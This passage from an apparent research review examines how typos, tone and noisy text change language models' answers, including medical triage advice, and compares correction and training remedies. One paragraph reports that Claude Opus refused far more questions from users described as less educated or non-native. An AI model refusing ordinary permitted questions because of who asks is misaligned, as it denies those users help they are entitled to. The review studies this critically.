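*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely reported study of such messages. The researchers altered 61 artificial messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving any tables of diagnoses and medicines intact. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

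To add typos, a program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, producing words like "somekthing". If the errors are spread evenly, about one word in seven contains one, which is close to the rate for the hasty phone typists described earlier. To change the tone, a small language model rewrote the message to sound unsure ("I think", "maybe") or colourful ("Oh god", "really").

The table gives the results in percentage points, after subtracting the changes seen when the researchers asked about the unaltered message again. The third column includes only cases with a clinician's answer to compare against.

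| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed either way | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed to "manage at home", wrongly | Visit no longer advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Unsure tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |

A colourful tone changed the home-care advice almost twice as often as typos did, and it moved far more patients towards managing at home. Typos had a 1.0-point effect in that direction, which was too small to distinguish from chance. If the first two columns count the same cases, as their definitions suggest, about six of the seven points for typos were changes towards more care. However, typos caused a small but statistically significant rise in patients wrongly told to stay at home.

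The comparison between typos and tone is imperfect because a language model rewrote the text to change its tone and may have changed other things too. Still, the smaller effect of typos does not support the popular account of the study. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that all nine alterations raised suggestions of self-management by 7 to 9 percent, but that figure is the rate at which home-care advice changed in either direction.

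An appendix to *The Medium is the Message* repeats the experiment without random sampling, but its figures are hard to interpret. It lists a 24.0% rate of changed home-care advice for unaltered messages, where there should have been no change, and a 24.8% rate for messages with typos.

In a second test, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 cases, presented either as a written description or through a simulated conversation. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points. Putting the text in lower case reduced it by 6.3 to 7.7 points, and swapping the patient's gender reduced it by 7.4 to 7.7, even though the researchers had removed cases where gender mattered. The similar losses from such different changes suggest that something common to all the altered runs lowered the scores, perhaps a difference in how the researchers measured the baseline. The test is therefore weak evidence about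 the effect of typos.

### Imperfect clinical text

Joshi and colleagues found less damage, though they tested different tasks. They had a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model, classify tweets by sentiment and medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers tested synthetic typos, words that sound alike and missing words, each at three levels. They sorted the summarised results into four groups, including "stable", a drop of less than 5% of the original score, and "collapsed", a drop of more than half.

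| Change to the text | Improved | Stable | Worse | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Words removed | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words did the most harm, presumably because the model can't recover a fact that is no longer there. Typos never caused a collapse in performance, even at the highest level, 50%. It isn't clear what 50% refers to, because Joshi and colleagues define the level as a share of characters but describe a procedure that picks words and then alters 20% to 50% of their letters.

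Some of the score improvements under typos are misleading. In one example, an abstract about gallbladder cancer carried the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumour). When typos fell on "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the expected label and its score rose, even though its original answer was medically reasonable and the typos had hidden the most important word in the text.

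*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) also describes language models as surprisingly robust to misspellings and slang from patients. It cites a model that still recognised the names of symptoms and traits after researchers replaced random letters in them. But recognising a term is easier than deciding what the patient should do, so this doesn't contradict the changes in advice.

### What doctors do with the same messages

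MIT News also reports that follow-up work found "these same changes" don't affect the accuracy of human clinicians. Neither of the two follow-up studies tested typos, so they don't show this for spelling.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. The students changed their recommendations less than the models did when the patient's gender or tone changed, but more when a language model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary.

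The second study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians on unaltered cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone became colourful. The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. On these, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. Selecting cases this way partly explains why the physicians' accuracy held steady, but it doesn't explain the models' losses.

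Most of the models in this study recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the changes often increased this tendency. In the 2025 study, the alterations tended to reduce the amount of care the models recommended. The studies used different models, cases and measures, so they don't support a general rule that informal writing makes a model either too cautious or too relaxed.

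### Misreading the message or judging the writer

A typo could change a model's advice for two reasons. The model might misread the message, for example by missing a misspelled symptom. Or it might interpret the message correctly but treat the spelling as a clue about the writer, and give different advice to someone who seems less educated, less fluent or less worried.

*Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that ChatGPT and Llama emphasized spelling mistakes when explaining the grades they gave. This is reasonable for essays, where spelling is part of the quality, but a patient's spelling is of little use in assessing a rash.

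Models can also answer differently depending on who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question without changing the question. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all scored lower when the user had little education or wasn't a native speaker. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models showed no such rise in refusals.

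These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the biographies explicitly stated details about the writer that a typo could only suggest. Reusens and colleagues' finding, described earlier, is closer to the case of typos, because answers got worse when a model detected, without being told, that the writer wasn't a native speaker.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues removed all mention of gender and asked each model to guess it. The best model was right only 55% of the time, but the alterations affected the advice differently for patients the model guessed were male and those it guessed were female. This doesn't show that the guess changed the advice. For example, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action in the cancer cases for a patient it guessed was female, but it may have guessed "male" because a case seemed urgent.

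The lower-case results are hard to explain by misreading. Text without capitals is about as easy to read as ordinary text, yet it shifted advice towards managing at home for more patients than typos did. A judgement about the writer explains the typo results less well, because it should push advice in a consistent direction, and typos mostly moved home-care advice towards more care but slightly reduced advice to see a clinician. A third explanation may fit the typo results better. When a model's possible answers to a case are nearly tied, any small change can alter which one it gives, as happened in the French test.

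Correcting the spelling before the model receives the message wouldn't separate misreading from a judgement about the writer, because it removes both the damaged words and the clue. Three other tests could:

1. Keep the misspelled message the same but change who typed it. One version would say that the patient did, and another that a receptionist took it down over the phone. Misreading should be equally common in both, while a judgement about the patient should weaken in the second.
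2. Put the typos either in the symptoms or in a greeting. Misreading should matter only in the symptoms, but a judgement about the writer could follow from either.
3. Ask the model in a separate run to restate the facts in clean words. If it restates them correctly but still changes its advice, misreading is an unlikely cause.

Khullar and colleagues ran a test similar to the third one on romanized health messages and found lower scores even where the model had apparently understood the text. All three tests would also need a baseline from repeated runs on clean messages.

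Spelling is occasionally relevant to a diagnosis. Suddenly being unable to write clearly can be a symptom of a stroke, and a doctor who noticed it would want to know more. A model should therefore give the advice that physicians would give after reading the same misspelled message, which may sometimes differ from their advice on a clean one.

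## Correcting the input or training on noise

Developers can deal with noise by correcting the text before the model reads it, changing how the model answers, or training the model to cope. Tao and colleagues write that spelling correction and normalization are still the dominant approach in deployed systems.

### Spell-checkers and word recognizers

A simple spell-checker looks at each word separately. For example, pyspellchecker, the free program from the search tests above, lists the dictionary words within two edits of an unknown word and picks the most frequent. If swapping two letters turns "loaf" into "lofa", then "loaf" and "sofa" are both one edit away, and the program may choose "sofa" even in a sentence about bread.

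A word recognizer is a model trained to predict the intended words from the misspelled ones and their neighbours. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton proposed one in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) as a defence against typos chosen by an attacker to fool a classifier. The classifier receives the recognizer's predictions instead of the original text. It doesn't need to be retrained, but its input includes any words the recognizer predicted wrongly.

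Zhu and colleagues compared several repairs on Llama-3.1-8B, with typos in 10% of words and 100 questions per test. The table shows the number of correct answers, calculated from the recovery rates they report.

| Repair | BoolQ, key slips | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, key slips | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Typos, no repair | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spell-checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
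| Warning that the text may contain errors | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Model corrects the text itself | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

The spell-checker recovered three questions on BoolQ with key slips, or 30% of the loss. With swapped letters, it lost one question on BoolQ and four on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues explain that it often replaced words containing swapped letters with fluent but wrong ones. With so few questions, none of these results is clearly different from zero.

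The same kind of tool looks better in *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025), where pyspellchecker raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 1.5 to 6 points in five of six tests with misspellings or look-alike characters. In the sixth, on simple equations in words, it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can use context to choose between "loaf" and "sofa", but it may also change text that was already correct. When Llama corrected its own input, its score on BoolQ fell from 73 to 13. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model guessing "yes" or "no" without the passage would still get about half the questions right. Most of Llama's replies probably weren't recognisable answers. On GSM8K, where there is no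 long passage to rewrite, the same method recovered half of the score lost to key slips.

A larger rewriter helped in only one case. On a different sample, Llama-3.3-70B's corrections raised the score on BoolQ with key slips from 72 to 80, one point above the clean score, but left the other three scores unchanged. The 70B model lost only one point when it answered GSM8K questions with key slips itself, so it could evidently read them. One would therefore expect its corrections to help a smaller model at least a little.

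Rewriting dictated text has the same weakness. In HIVE, conversational phrasing lowered accuracy by 7.4%. When Hu and colleagues had a model tighten the wording but keep the clause order, accuracy still fell by 7.0% with one rewriting model and 8.1% with another.

### Finding the errors first

A corrector would do less harm if it changed only the words that were wrong. Zhu and colleagues built one that checks for three signs of a typo: the word is rare, a small language model assigns it a low probability, and it splits into unusually many tokens for its length. A majority vote of these signs identified typos fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81 out of 1. The corrector then replaced each suspect word with a common word one or two edits away.

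The corrector restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time, but accuracy didn't clearly improve in any of eight tests and fell in one. This is partly because errors add up. A 40-word problem with typos in 10% of its words has four typos, and at a success rate of 68%, the chance of restoring all four is 21%. Zhu and colleagues also argue that a wrong replacement does more harm than the typo, because a fragment is at least recognizable as an error. Their corrector did not significantly harm clean text.

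None of the three signs can reveal a wrong number because, as with the 84 apples earlier, a corrupted numeral is still a valid numeral. If a swap turns "a baker sells 16 loaves" into "a baker sells 61 loaves", the noisy problem is identical to a clean problem with a different answer, so no program that sees only this text can determine which one the writer meant. Even if a program could detect that "61" was wrong, it would have to choose among the eighteen other two-digit numbers that are one changed digit or one swap away.

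A program could flag a mistyped number only if something else constrains it, such as when a text gives a month 61 days or a bill's items don't add up to the total. The program should then ask the writer for the correct number instead of guessing.

### Warnings and two-step prompts

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt warning that the text may contain errors. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, this lowered scores on all four tests by 4 to 15 points. A similar warning also didn't help in the Korean speech tests described earlier. The loss on BoolQ is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Testing the same warning on clean questions would show whether its wording alone lowers scores.

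Mu and colleagues report much better results from a method called Robustness of Prompting, which separates correction from answering:

1. GPT-4o makes noisy copies of sample questions.
2. From pairs of noisy and clean questions, it writes an instruction for correcting errors. A model uses this instruction to correct each new question.
3. From corrected questions and their answers, it writes a second instruction for solving the task. The answering model receives this instruction with the corrected question.

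The instructions are ordinary. The one for typos begins "Correct the spelling errors and improve the readability of the text". An ablation with GPT-3.5-Turbo, on text with letters shuffled or replaced within words, shows which step matters.

| Method | AQUA | GSM8K | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question, no remedy | 74.0 | 75.7 | 95.7 |
| Noisy question, no remedy | 57.9 | 69.1 | 89.2 |
| Corrected first | 61.0 | 73.8 | 94.7 |
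| Solving instruction only | 57.9 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Told to correct and answer in one step | 53.2 | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| Both steps | 63.0 | 73.9 | 95.3 |

Correcting the question first recovered almost half of the average loss, and the second instruction added less than a point. (The paper's main results give 72.9 instead of 73.9 for both steps on GSM8K. If 72.9 is correct, the second instruction slightly lowered the score there.) Asking for a correction and an answer together did worse on average than using no remedy.

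These results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both groups found that a single prompt that mentions errors tends to do harm, and that a separate correction step recovers part of the loss on maths with simple typos. The remaining differences probably come from the noise and the tasks. Mu and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate their noisy questions and instructed it to keep them answerable, so it probably left most numbers unchanged. Their questions were also short, with no long passage for a corrector to damage.

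The gains shrink with better models. On AQUA, the same kind of noise lowered the average score of GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini only from 82.8 to 81.5, and the two-step method brought it back to 82.8. AQUA has about 250 questions, so the difference is three or four answers per model. Mu and colleagues compare their method on noisy questions with an ordinary prompt on clean ones, but they don't report the method's score on clean questions. A developer would need that score before applying the method to every message.

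Once its two instructions are written, the method uses about 795 tokens per misspelled question, 27% more than the 628 used with no remedy, and the second call to a model adds a delay. Including the tokens used to write the instructions, which happens only once, raises the average to 1,493 per question.

### Restricting the possible answers

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, restrict the model's output instead of correcting the input. Their method subtracts a penalty from the probability of every token that isn't on a list of allowed answers, such as the letters A to E. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, a penalty of 1 lowers "The" to −0.4, so "B" scores higher. The method adds up these scores over the steps of the reply and picks the highest total.

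Combined with a prompt that lists the allowed letters, the method reportedly raised Gemma 3 1B's score on noisy MMLU questions from 0% to 39%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scored 0% wasn't producing letters in the expected form. Yao and colleagues describe mainly irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:", and they counted only exact matches as correct. Their method therefore repairs the format of the answer. The results give no evidence about misspelled questions, and the method works only where a developer can list the possible answers in advance.

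### Random splits in training

Zhu and colleagues conclude that prompts and repairs come too late, and that models need to learn robustness in training. But they didn't test any training method, and part of their argument applies to training too, because even a better-trained model can't recover a swapped digit if the text shows no sign of the swap.

One method they point to is BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced in 2020. It varies how the tokenizer splits words during training. Each time the tokenizer looks for a pair to merge, it ignores every possible merge with a fixed probability, say 10%, and it stops when no merge is left. The toy tokenizer from the beginning of this report, which learned to merge "u" with "g" and then "h" with "ug", would split "hugs" in three ways:

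| Merge ignored | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | hug + s | 81% |
| "h" with "ug" | h + ug + s | 9% |
| "u" with "g" | h + u + g + s | 10% |

The model learns that all three sequences stand for the same word, so the fragments a typo produces should be more familiar to it. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) adds that this matters most for languages with little training data, where shared tokenizers often split words into too many pieces. It cites a related method that gained up to 2.5 points on a multilingual benchmark.

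However, every version of "hugs" is still spelled correctly, so BPE-dropout prepares a model for fragmented words but not for wrong letters, which seem to cause most of the damage. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) tested changes in how the tokenizer split the text, not changes in spelling. It found that fine-tuning a small Llama model with BPE-dropout helped it read unusual splits, including splits chosen to mislead it. Methods that sample the possible splits more evenly did as well or better.

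In *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026), a model trained with BPE-dropout predicted text 1.4% worse than an ordinary model at the normal vocabulary size. When both were limited to 2,048 vocabulary entries, and so to much smaller pieces, the BPE-dropout model did far better, at 1.93 bits per byte against 2.37 (lower is better).

### Training on noisy copies

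The more direct method is to add errors to the training text. As described earlier, this helped translation systems and search retrievers considerably, but those were small models trained for one task. A large language model's training text already contains many typos, so adding more helps less.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on about 123,000 requests and answers, varying the share of altered requests from none to all. Misspelling was one of six alterations; the others deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words. On MMLU with every instruction altered, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.9 after training on clean requests and 69.2 after training on only altered ones, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.7 and 61.2. Training on altered requests hardly changed scores on clean instructions.

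The effect was larger on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With all instructions altered, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.6 after clean training and 54.8 after training in which half the requests were noisy. But it had scored 54.9 before either kind of training. Including noisy requests avoided the drop seen after clean training, but didn't make the model more robust than it was originally.

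Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to answer correctly when random characters replaced some of the letters, and compared them with models fine-tuned on clean text. They claim improvements of up to 19% under noise with no loss on clean text. The AG News task is to identify the topic of a news story, and the SST-2 task is to decide whether a film review is positive. The table shows the difference noisy training made, in points.

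| Model and task | Clean | 5% of characters | 10% of characters | 30% of characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AG News | +1 | −3 | +2 | +13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | −3 | −2 | −2 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | −4 | −5 | −3 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +19 |

The 19 points are the best of the four results, measured at a noise rate that would damage about five in six five-letter words. Few people make that many typos. With 5% of characters altered, which damages between a fifth and a quarter of such words, noisy training lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. It also lowered accuracy on clean text by 3 or 4 points in two of them, contrary to the claim. For ordinary typos, these figures give little reason to train on noise.

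Tao and colleagues also measured how far character noise shifted the models' next-token probabilities. Training on character noise reduced the average shift from 0.30 to 0.17, but so did training on text with missing words. Some of the gain may therefore come from further training rather than from learning to handle typos. A third group of models, trained for just as long on clean text, would show whether it does.

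Training on noisy text can also damage a model. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of a finished model on noisy text at a fairly high learning rate, the model seemed to become less sensitive to noise, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to almost zero. Lowering the learning rate tenfold avoided this and raised the model's SST-2 score by 5 to 8 points.

### Matching clean and noisy answers

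A model can also be trained on its own outputs, as in the self-teaching method for retrievers. Hu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer clean questions and kept the correct answers. They then trained it to give the same answers to altered versions of those questions, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows accuracy on altered versions that the model hadn't seen in training.

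| Training | Clean | Conversational speech | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| Strong (more added weights, faster learning) | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Gentle | 60.3 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Gentle, with internal vectors also matched | 60.2 | 56.5 | 58.2 |

Strong training closed the gap mostly by lowering the clean score, which fell 2.9 points while the conversational score rose only 1.1. Gentle training nearly preserved the clean score but didn't help with speech. Penalising attention to words like "um" made no difference.

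Hu and colleagues conclude that light fine-tuning can't remove the harm from altered input in general. Their results support a narrower conclusion, since they cover only one model and only spoken phrasing. The difficulty with spoken phrasing was working out how the facts fit together, which is a different problem from recognising a misspelled word. Whether the same training would help with typos remains open.

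### Cost, coverage and harm

The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each remedy works, because none of these studies tested slang, dialect or other deliberate spellings.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Noise it covers | Harm to clean text | Harm to deliberate spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary spell-checker | Very small | Non-words close to a common word | Changes rare words and names | High |
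| Rewriting by a language model | A second call for each message | Typos, look-alikes and some wrong real words | May alter or answer the text | High |
| Warning in the prompt | A few words | No benefit shown | Unknown | Low |
| Restricted answers | Small | Badly formatted answers | Little, if the answers can be listed | None |
| Random splits | Training | Unusual splits of correct words | About 1.4% worse prediction in one test | Low |
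| Noisy training copies | Training | The kinds of noise included | Up to 4 points in Tao and colleagues' tests | Low |

Correcting the input suits systems that depend on exact words, such as keyword search, and older or smaller models that handle typos badly. It is a poor default for a strong chat model, because it can recover little accuracy and may lose a name, a number or the writer's tone. Remedies applied during training leave the message as the person wrote it. A prompt could also preserve the original message by including it alongside a suggested correction, which would let the model ignore a bad correction, but none of these studies tried this.
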